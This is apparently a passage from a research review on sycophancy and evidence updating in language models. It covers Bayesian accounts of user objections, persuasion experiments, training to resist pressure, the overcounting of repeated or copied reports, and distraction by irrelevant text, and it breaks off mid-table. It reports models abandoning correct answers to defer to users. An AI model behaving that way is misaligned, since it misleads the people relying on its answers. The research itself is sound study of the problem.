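Suppose users object to 60 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones, and a model has just given an answer with a confidence of 0.90. After an objection, the odds that the answer is right are

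(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.6) = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. It should reverse its answer only if users object to wrong answers more than nine times as often as to right ones. Sycophancy means moving further towards a user's view than the information in that view warrants. On these figures, a drop in confidence to 0.40 instead of 0.75 would be sycophantic.

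If there are more than two options, a user's bare doubt is an even weaker reason to switch, because the user hasn't said which other answer is right. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to option A and splits the rest evenly among three others. The same objection lowers A to 0.33 but raises each of the others only to 0.22, so A is still the best answer.

When a user moves on without objecting, that is also evidence that the answer was right. On the same figures, users accept 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, so the model's confidence should rise from 0.90 to 0.95. A model that loses confidence after objections but gains none when users don't object will be too unsure on average.

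Real users' objections may carry much less information than the one in this example. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct. After a challenge, users who replied pushed back against 23.8 percent of incorrect positions and 19.3 percent of correct ones. After an endorsement, the figures were 12.2 and 7.2 percent. At these rates, pushback would lower a confidence of 0.90 that the assistant's position is correct only to 0.88 after a challenge and 0.84 after an endorsement.

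Errors by the judge would make the two rates look more similar than they are. When a different model judged a sample of the challenges, the gap was wider (26.6 percent against 13.8 percent), enough to lower 0.90 to 0.82. These users were also defending their own opinions, and people checking a fact may object more selectively.

Many experiments replace the user with another language model, whose objections can be far more informative than a real person's. Huang's main simulated user pushed back against 49 percent of incorrect challenges and 21 percent of correct ones. It even disputed endorsements of the opinion it was supposed to hold. A model that defers to this simulated user by the right amount would defer too much to real people.

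### When other cues are evidence

The same defence applies to other cues, because speakers usually mention things for a reason. A user who repeats a claim may have checked it again, and one who mentions that the washing machine stands in an unheated garage probably suspects that the cold matters. When an experimenter picks a number at random or pastes in a stray sentence, there is no such reason, but the model may have no way to detect this.

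A model that doesn't know how the experimenter chose a cue can therefore be justified in giving it a little weight, even if the cue's likelihood ratio in the experiment is exactly 1. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. A model can sometimes follow good evidence to a wrong answer or reach the right one through an unsupported guess.

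This defence justifies only shifts that match the evidence such a cue usually provides. It doesn't apply when the prompt says that a number came from a wheel of fortune, or that an adviser is right only half the time, as in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. The weight a model gives to a user's disagreement should also depend on what the user could know. A user standing next to a washing machine can hear whether it hums, but has no special knowledge of the latitude of Ban Pa Sak.

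Experimenters can choose questions on which a user's view gives the model very little evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) describes three precautions: using claims about the world where users are unlikely to know something the model doesn't, writing prompts that add no evidence, and filtering out any prompts that still do. The user's belief could still be weak evidence, but a large shift in the model's answer would be hard to justify.

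### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate sycophancy from rational updating on questions where nobody knows the correct posterior. They ask a model for its prior on a claim and for the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the posterior these numbers imply. The model also states its posterior directly under three conditions: the prompt contains no opinion, says a named person believes the claim, or says the user does.

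In the washing machine example, the implied posterior after the humming is 0.63. Suppose the model gives that probability when it sees no opinion, but 0.68 when "Emma" blames the pump and 0.80 when the user does. Emma's opinion adds about 1 deciban, and the same opinion from the user adds a further 2.7. Atwell and colleagues count those 2.7 decibans as sycophancy.

The models predicted how conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average shifts, converted to decibans.

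| Model | Shift towards another person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.2 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

Every model gave the user's opinion extra weight, but for the last two, that extra weight would move a belief of 0.50 by less than two percentage points. GPT-4o-mini responded mainly to the presence of an opinion, whoever held it.

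The comparison with another person is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who mentions only one side's supporter may be hinting at their own view, so the first column could include some hidden sycophancy. The users had no special access to the facts, so there is little justification for giving their views extra weight, as there could be in settings where the user knows the situation.

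A second measure is the gap between the posterior a model states and the one its own numbers imply. With no opinion in the prompt, the typical gap ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral. Adding the user's opinion changed the gap by at most 6 points and shrank it for some models, so most of the inconsistency was present without the opinion.

Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the error where a model was already overreacting and usually reduced it where the model was underreacting. The increase follows from arithmetic, since raising a number that is already too high must move it further from the target. Where the error shrank, sycophancy offset the model's underreaction.

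The target is only as accurate as the model's own likelihoods. A model that wrongly thinks all stopped machines hum equally often will look perfectly consistent if it ignores the humming. The target also gives the user's opinion no weight, so a justified shift towards a well-informed user counts as a departure from it. An experimenter could fix this by also asking how probable the user's opinion would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

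The scores can also exaggerate the effect of training. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers, and the extra weight it gave to a user's opinion over another person's fell from 5.1 decibans to 0.5. But its shift towards a user's opinion fell by only a third, while its shift towards another person's opinion rose from about zero to 2.9 decibans, so the training had mostly made the model treat other people's opinions like the user's.

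If models shift their answers to please the user, they should shift less when the user cannot see the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This suggests that the models gave weak evidence too much weight, and makes flattery a less likely explanation.

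### The same argument in a new turn or side by side

When the user gives a reason for disagreeing, the model can check that reason. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had several models answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, then picked out pairs of answers that disagreed. Each model then received the rival answer and its reasoning, either as a user's follow-up to the model's own answer or alongside that answer in a single prompt that asked it to choose the more accurate one. The model's own answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the rival answer was right in the others.

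Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when the two answers were presented side by side. Llama 3.3 70B adopted it in 86.0 percent of cases as a follow-up and 56.5 percent side by side. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 36.2 and 26.5 percent. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, at 37.6 percent as a follow-up and 46.1 percent side by side.

The follow-up format differs in that the rival argument comes from the user, appears last and challenges an answer the model has already given. Results from Kumaran and colleagues suggest that having already answered should make the model less likely to change its answer, so something else must outweigh that effect. The follow-up also implies that someone read the first answer and still disagreed, which is slight evidence against it. But the extra switching did not improve the answers on average across all eight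 models.

| How the rival answer arrived | Adopted when the model was right | Adopted when the model was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31% | 56% | 25 |
| Follow-up, full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 |
| Follow-up, half of the reasoning | 34% | 52% | 18 |
| Follow-up, answer only | 16% | 32% | 15 |

A perfect judge would score 0 percent in the first column and 100 percent in the second. More reasoning widened the gap between the columns, so the models did get some information from the arguments. But it also nearly tripled the rate at which they gave up right answers. A careful checker would accept fewer wrong answers after seeing the faulty reasoning behind them. A blunt "The answer should be C", with no reason given, changed the models' answers more often than a full argument did.

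Models can also give evidence less weight when it is worded as the user's opinion. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a note that supported the correct answer. When the prompt introduced it as a reference note, the models corrected 54 to 64 percent of their wrong answers on average. When the same text followed the words "I think", they corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer. Giving the user's word less weight is reasonable if a reference note is more reliable than a user's recollection, and it is the opposite of blind deference. Yet one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, also gave up 70.5 percent of its right answers when a user only suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?"

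### Suggestions that arrive one at a time

A user may also keep offering alternatives without arguing for any of them, as patients often do with possible diagnoses. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models this way in Stick-or-Switch, an experiment reported in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. The questions came from two medical exam datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, and from difficult real cases published in the JAMA journals.

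The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. The user then offers the other wrong options one per turn, each time asking the model to stick with its answer or switch. On MedQA, the models answered 57 percent of questions correctly on average when they saw all the options at once, but they kept the correct answer through the series of suggestions on only 41 percent. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on each of the three benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell by 17 points on the JAMA cases.

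Small risks add up in this design. A model that switches to each wrong suggestion 10 percent of the time will keep only 73 percent of its right answers after three suggestions. The test is also harsher than an ordinary conversation because it ends at the first wrong switch, so the model can't change back.

In another version, the researchers removed the correct option, so the right response was "None of the above". GPT-5.2 kept this response to the end for 70 percent of MedQA questions and 49 percent in each of the other two sets. Guo and colleagues report that models defend these abstentions less well than correct options. But their table compares the abstentions with the single-prompt accuracies from the first test, apparently by mistake, so the size of the drop is unclear.

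The most useful version tests whether a model can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The model first chooses "None of the above" over a wrong option. The user then suggests either the correct answer or another wrong one.

| Model | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, MedQA | 4% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2, JAMA cases | 20% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 15% | 92% |
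| GPT-4o, JAMA cases | 53% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, MedQA | 49% | 48% |
| Average of all 17 models, MedQA | 36% | 66% |

Guo and colleagues say that most of the models tend towards "blind switching", which means switching to right and wrong suggestions at nearly equal rates. The Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters clearly did this, and the two smallest models, with about 1 billion parameters each, did it in most cases. The others usually switched to right suggestions much more often than to wrong ones, although many still accepted far too many wrong ones.

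The three Qwen3 models may have been answering the stick-or-switch question at random, which would be a problem with the format rather than deference to the user. All three switched about half of the time, whatever the suggestion. In the first test, they kept about 6 percent of right answers on MedQA and 13 percent on the other two benchmarks, close to the chances of flipping four heads in a row and three in a row.

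### Misleading and corrective persuasion

Stick-or-Switch makes suggestions without arguing for them, while DuET-PD, an experiment described in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), adds arguments. A model answers a multiple-choice question, and a simulated user then argues against the answer for three turns. The user argues for the correct answer if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong answer if it was right. The researchers repeat the question after each turn and leave this check out of the conversation history.

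On knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 85 percent of corrections but also gave up 51 percent of its right answers when given misleading arguments. The averages across nine models were 93 and 79 percent. On questions about safety, such as how to handle toxic content, the averages were 54 and 52 percent, so the models were almost as likely to give up a right answer as to accept a correction. Most of the change came after the first persuasive turn.

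Some of the misleading messages cited invented statistics or experts. Real ones would be good evidence, so how much a model should update on these messages depends on how often users make things up. The bare claim "The correct answer is actually B" is a cleaner test of deference. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave up 32 percent of their right answers after bare claims and 41 percent after claims with evidence. The seven open models gave up about 75 percent in both cases, so whether the user gave a reason made little difference.

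Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested only misleading persuasion, using up to four messages to challenge each model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The six models differed widely. On average, GPT-4o-mini resisted on 72 percent of questions and Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) on 3.5 percent. Larger models did not always resist more. Qwen2.5 resisted on 49 percent of questions with 7 billion parameters and on 32.5 percent with 72 billion.

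These scores reflect more than firmness. Huang and colleagues count every question on which a model did not go from right to wrong, so a model also gets credit for questions it got wrong from the start. They also kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95 percent confidence, which may have favoured the closely related GPT-4o-mini.

Asking models to state their confidence lowered their average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers had expected it to help models hold their ground, as it does with people. Stated confidence usually fell over several turns before an answer changed, so a drop could be an early warning.

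### What resistance costs

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on a test that uses only misleading arguments. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to recognise and reject persuasion, which raised its resistance from 60 to 99 percent. They never tried to correct a wrong answer, so this result doesn't show whether the model got better at judging arguments or just became more stubborn.

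Tan and colleagues tested both, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained one version on examples of resisting misleading arguments and another on a mixture that also included examples of accepting corrections. The last column of the table combines their results to show the share of final answers that would be right if a user challenged every initial answer, right or wrong.

| Questions and training | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
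|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no extra training | 97% | 99% | 63% |
| Knowledge, resistance only | 7% | 14% | 43% |
| Knowledge, both kinds of example | 74% | 89% | 66% |
| Safety, no extra training | 94% | 72% | 24% |
| Safety, resistance only | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Safety, both kinds of example | 14% | 70% | 84% |

On knowledge questions, training for resistance alone made the final answers much worse. Only 37 percent of the model's initial answers were right, so most of the challenges were corrections, which the trained version rejected. On safety questions, the same training gave the best result because it also raised the share of right initial answers to 90 percent, leaving few errors to correct. The value of resistance depends on how often the model is initially right and how often its users are. The calculation also favors resistance because it assumes that users object to right answers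 as often as to wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to withstand pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 gave up fell by 33 points after the training, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when it received a supporting note also fell, by 54 points. Training on both goals together reduced the trade-off, but each of the four models still showed it on at least one of the four datasets.

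Newer models show the same link between deferring to users and deferring to reliable sources. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent. Half of the suggestions corrected wrong answers, so Opus's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it is less sycophantic. When the same suggestions came from a source with a reputation for reliability, Opus adopted 27 percent and Sonnet 98 percent. Opus may have been more confident in its first answers, but that can't explain why models told to defer less to the user also deferred less to reliable sources, which the instructions did not mention.

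To look for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues searched two open models for the weights that most supported giving in to users and set 1,000 of them to zero. The models gave in less often, and their general abilities were almost unchanged. But they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, although the search had used no examples of such corrections. A separate search using only examples with reliable sources found about a third of the same weights. Because the overlap is only partial, it may be possible to reduce one behaviour without the other, but none of the methods they tested did so.

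## The same claim repeated, and several reports from one source

Users often repeat a claim to persuade the model. A message that adds nothing new should not change the model's belief. But Hasher and colleagues found that repeated statements often seem truer to people, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

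### Truer, or just more familiar

Familiarity can also make things seem more likeable or important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. To separate this from an increase in perceived truth, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, measured truth, interest, importance and sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement is). They wrote 100 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland". A thousand people rated some of them on one attribute, then rated a second set that included some of the earlier statements. GPT-3, an early large model, did the same task a thousand times. For both people and GPT-3, earlier exposure raised ratings of truth but not of the other attributes.

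Newer models respond to repetition in different ways. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models play a social media user. Each model read five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed, and 15 others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

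| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues find an illusory truth effect in Gemma, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They find only a mere exposure effect in Qwen, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not clearly change, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

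This classification matters to researchers who want models to imitate people. It matters less for belief updating, because Gemma and Qwen both gave repeated statements truth ratings about one point higher without new evidence. Qwen also rated the statements more important, but that doesn't make its error smaller.

Repetition raised the ratings of doubtful statements the most. According to the line that Bouleimen and colleagues fitted to Gemma's ratings, repetition raises a score of 2 to 3.6, but a score of 6 only to 6.1.

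The experiment compares five exposures with none, so a single exposure might have had the same effect. The model's own comments on the repeated post also stayed in the context. An approving comment alone could raise the later rating, much as Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible earlier answer raised confidence.

### Paraphrases against separate documents

Many assistants add web search results to their context, where the same argument may appear several times in different words. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied this with GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions (such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory) and about 15,000 web documents that take a side.

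For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each of four models up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document, which GPT-4o had written. The models changed 63 to 68 percent of their answers after distinct documents and 70 to 76.5 percent after paraphrases.

With only one or two documents in the context, distinct documents changed more of Llama 3.1 70B's answers than paraphrases did, but paraphrases overtook them as the number of documents grew. Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as if it were consensus.

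That may be right, but other differences could affect the comparison. A single document cannot be redundant, so any difference with only one document must come from something else, such as the choice of document or GPT-4o's wording. The average question also has fewer than five documents on each side, so the distinct documents may often have run out while the paraphrases continued. That would have given the paraphrases more chances to change the answer.

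Naphade also left out web addresses and dates, so the models had no indication that the paraphrases came from a single source. A reader could reasonably assume that ten differently worded texts had ten authors. This could justify giving paraphrases as much weight as distinct documents, but not more.

Repetition had less effect when the context already contained one document on each side. In that setting, distinct documents influenced Llama more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases still had more influence on some smaller models in some cases. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point. However, Naphade asked for the reasoning after the models had answered, and models tend not to change an answer that is already in the context.

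### The same table twice

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) distinguished the effect of repeated text from that of agreement between sources. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, about an invented person, place or product. In the main comparison, an invented government agency supplied one table and an invented social media user supplied the other. The models had to pick one version immediately, and the researchers measured how much the source labels changed the probability of each answer.

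Most models trusted government agencies more than newspapers, and newspapers more than individuals. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media version extra support in three ways and measured how much the models' preference changed.

| Support for the social media version | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30.0 |
| Two users each supply an identical table | 33.9 |
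| One table carries the names of both users | 6.2 |

A second copy of the same user's table led all 13 models to favour the social media version. This 30-point response is an error, because the copy added no new evidence. Adding a second user's name to a single table had little effect, so the models responded mainly to how often the text appeared. The small response to the second name may be about right, because a second user might provide new evidence, but one user could also have copied the other.

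The researchers also told the models to assess each source's credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect but usually did not restore the models' original preference for the government agency.

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer prompts with a repeated table the way the original model would answer them without the repeat. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points. They tested the model on government and social media sources after training it only on newspapers and private individuals. The trained model also reacted less when two users supplied identical tables. This is an improvement if one user copied the other, but it could be a loss if they found the same fact independently.

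### How agreeing messages add up

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how a model responds when a message suggests an answer. In their arithmetic experiments, a user or a tool supplies a result that is often wrong, such as 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The researchers measured the log-odds of the suggested answer against the correct one, with and without the message. In simplified form, their formula is

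log-odds after = w × log-odds before + push of the message

Under Bayes' rule, w is 1 and the push is the weight of evidence. In nine open models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discarded part of their earlier belief. If a second message arrives, the formula applies again, starting from the belief the first message produced.

As a made-up example of repetition, suppose w is 0.5, the suggested answer starts at −6 decibans, and each message raises it by 10. The table compares the formula with Bayes' rule.

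| Messages | Formula, in decibans | Bayes' rule, independent messages | Bayes' rule, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 34 | 4 |
| 8 | 19.9 | 74 | 4 |

Each message halves the influence of everything before it, so the total levels off at 20 decibans. A model that followed the formula would give too much weight to copies and, after the first few messages, too little to independent agreement. By the eighth message, its original belief would have almost no influence.

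The models partly behaved this way. When two different messages suggested the same answer, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The difference was 39 to 71 percent of the first message's effect, depending on the model. Under Bayes' rule, there should be no difference if the messages are independent.

Exact repeats did not fit the formula. The models largely discounted an identical second message but still gave weight to a different one. Discounting a copy is correct, and this finding seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues' results.

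A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. In the arithmetic experiments, one message pushed the suggested answer up by at least 30 decibans, which may have left little room for a repeat to raise it further. The tables described invented things that the models knew nothing about, and the two versions were equally plausible, so a small push can decide between them.

### What a second report should add

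Many repeated reports fall somewhere between pure copies and separate pieces of evidence. Suppose three websites report that the maker of the washing machine has recalled its pump. If each site found this out separately, the three reports are much stronger evidence than one. If two sites copied the third, their reports add no evidence. If three journalists listened to the same spokesperson, the second and third reports help to rule out the possibility that the first journalist misheard, but not the possibility that the spokesperson was wrong.

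Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this in a setup where the correct answer can be calculated exactly. A hidden fact is either true or false. A source is right about it with probability a, and each report misstates its source with probability e. They chose a and e so that any single report is right 65 percent of the time, and varied only the dependence, which is the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source.

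If three reports from one source agree, their likelihood ratio is

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] / [ae³ + (1 − a)(1 − e)³]

The top line adds the probabilities of the two ways all three reports can be right. Either the source was right and every report was faithful, or the source was wrong and every report misstated it. The bottom line does the same for three wrong reports. At a dependence of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so the ratio is 0.387/0.135 = 2.87. With even starting odds, this gives a probability of 0.74.

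The next table measures the added evidence in units of one independent report, which is worth 2.7 decibans.

| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Probability after three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

Even moderate dependence between reports removes most of the value of a third one. But later reports from a shared source can still add some evidence, and counting each source only once can discard it.

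The calculation requires knowing how the reports depend on each other, which may not be clear from the reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no fixed rule can be right in every case if it uses only what the reports state and how reliable each one is. For two agreeing reports, each with a reliability of 0.65, and an even prior, the correct probability that the claim is true is 0.65 if one report is a copy of the other and 0.78 if they are independent. Any single answer must be at least 6 percentage points off in one of these cases.

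A reader who does not know where a report came from can still average over the possibilities, weighting them by how common copying is. Copying is very common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9 percent of 200,000 English news articles. This is a lower bound, since the sample left out many possible matches.

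They also classified 150 of the matching pairs. In 123, the outlets shared material, mostly through news agencies, common ownership or syndication. The other 27 were false matches caused by standard page text. No pair came from two outlets independently writing the same story in the same words. Near-identical wording is therefore strong evidence of copying, and a model could use it without any note about where the reports came from.

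### Four models that knew the dependence

Shao and colleagues told four models the prior, the reliability of the reports, the exact dependence between them and the source of each one. Each of the 2,976 cases contained six reports, three from each of two sources. The models only had to weigh the reports correctly, not discover any connection between them.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, both set to low reasoning, matched the exact posterior to within 0.001 in all but one or two cases. The other two models, which had reasoning switched off, made opposite errors.

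Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence. It treated three pure copies as roughly 2.9 independent reports, which would raise an even prior to about 0.86 instead of the correct 0.65. GPT-6-luna changed its beliefs by only about 28 percent of the correct amount, and its most common answer was the prior.

Written work seems to help even without a reasoning mode. In a follow-up, the researchers told the models to output only the answer. Haiku then gave almost exact answers in 75 of the same 998 cases, down from 375, and its average output shrank from 189 tokens to 15. This fits what Filbry and colleagues found about reasoning before answering.

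The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. They measured error as the root-mean-square distance from the exact posterior, in percentage points. When the reports were independent, the instruction made the models discard useful evidence. Opus and GPT-6.1-sol followed it perfectly, and their error rose from less than 1 point to 21. Haiku's error rose from 12 to 21.

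When the reports were copies, the same instruction was correct, and it reduced Haiku's error from 18 points to 3. Opus and GPT-6.1-sol were already right without it, so they had no room to improve.

Luna improved slightly on independent reports, from 28 points to 25, even though it rarely followed the instruction. Where the instruction implied an answer other than the prior, Luna gave that answer in only 1 of 415 cases. The instruction made Luna answer with the prior slightly less often, which happened to bring its answers closer to the truth.

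An instruction like this helps a model that overcounts copies but worsens the answers of one that already handles dependence well. A gentler note that copies add nothing, but that different reports from the same source may still add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models. However, it fixed little of Haiku's overcounting.

The success of Opus and GPT-6.1-sol relied on precise information that real conversations seldom provide. Given only a verbal description of the dependence, Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 435. With the precise information, both had done so in all 998. An exact match was no longer a fair standard because the models had less information, but they still gave less weight to agreeing reports when the dependence was stronger.

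### Three copies of a false report

Metales and colleagues tested four models on material closer to ordinary news. They invented people, made false claims about them, and asked the models whether each claim was true. The models could know only what the reports stated about these people. The models accepted true claims about other invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the experiment measures how models respond to reports, not how well they detect lies.

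Three copies of a report should have the same effect as one. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | phi4, 14 billion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
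| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a table listing the shared source | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Three different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

For Llama and phi4, copies from different outlets had almost the same effect as confirmations. Repetition affected Llama only when the outlet names differed, but it affected phi4 even when the reports came from a single outlet. The note about the shared source made no significant difference to either model. Llama accepted fewer claims when a table listed the same wire-story number beside each report, but the table didn't affect phi4.

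Flash already believed most single reports, so copies could add little. Pro came closest to treating unlabelled copies as one report, since the rise from 64 to 76 percent was not statistically significant. Three different wordings convinced it much more easily. That is partly reasonable, because different wording can indicate separate reporting, but any language model can now reword a story in seconds.

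Pro overreacted to the note. If three copies are worth one report, it should have accepted them about 64 percent of the time, as it did single reports. It accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim that came with the note. Metales and colleagues suggest that Pro treated the note as a warning about the story. Having to choose between "True" and "False" probably exaggerated the error. When Pro could also answer "Unsure", it accepted only 11 percent of single reports and answered "Unsure" for all the copies that carried the note.

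More copies were not always more persuasive. After ten copies, Llama accepted 44 percent of claims and phi4 accepted 50 percent, well below their rates after three. When the three copies appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell from 90 to 55 percent and Pro's from 76 to 50. Some distrust of identical text makes sense here, because rival news organisations rarely publish the same words by chance.

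### Failing to notice and failing to use

A model can overcount related reports because it does not detect that they are related, or because it has this information but does not use it. A note about the shared source can correct the overcounting in the first case, but may not help if the model already has that information.

The GroupQA results cannot distinguish between them, because the models had to infer from the text alone that the paraphrases had one origin. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, the same username appeared above both copies of the table. Phi4 was told plainly that the reports came from one wire story, and Haiku was given the exact dependence. Missing information therefore cannot explain the errors in these three cases. Phi4 may still have failed to process the note properly, which a separate question about the origin of the reports could have checked.

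A model that answers that question correctly may still form a wrong belief. Shao and colleagues cite work on medical evidence by Krishna and colleagues, in which models gave too much weight to several reports of the same trial even when they identified the connection.

Kawada and Kellis found an extreme case of this gap in logic puzzles, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. They asked 12 models to check proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. Eleven rejected 90 to 100 percent of these when they could work through the check. Kawada and Kellis then presented the same wrong solutions as suggestions while the models solved the puzzles. The models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the solutions they had rejected.

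Software can avoid both failures by removing copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulated news stream, showing the models only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied lies the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most about 4 points.

The method depends on finding the copies. Ordinary text matching detected none of the articles that three language models had reworded. A second test, which checks whether a later article introduces new names and numbers, caught 81 to 91 percent of these rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised only 17 percent of the real articles that shared a source with another article. Journalists who rewrite an agency story or a press release usually add facts of their own. Deleting such an article loses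 those facts, and counting it as a fully independent report gives the shared part too much weight.

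## Irrelevant text in the conversation

Unlike a repeated claim, much of a long conversation is irrelevant to the question. Suppose the user with the washing machine adds that it came with a free box of detergent. This has no bearing on whether the pump has failed, so the probability that it has should stay at 0.63.

### A spare sentence in a mathematics problem

The earliest of these tests used school arithmetic problems, which have one right answer that an irrelevant sentence doesn't change. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) introduced GSM-IC, a set of such problems with irrelevant information added. All the prompting methods it tested were sensitive to the additions. Telling models that they could ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

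*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) later introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of math problems with added clauses that don't affect the calculation. In the problem about Jay's snowballs, such a clause might mention that five of them were smaller than the rest, which could lead a model to subtract five. Accuracy dropped sharply, and for some models it did not recover even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem, which showed what to calculate.

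The same paper is better known for reporting that accuracy also falls when only the names and numbers change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test on 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They did not repeat the test that added extra clauses.

Newer models are still less accurate when a problem includes an irrelevant passage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an added passage. The passages were typically 37 words long and looked relevant but had no effect on the answer. They lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with them.

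| Models | Right without the passage | Right with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
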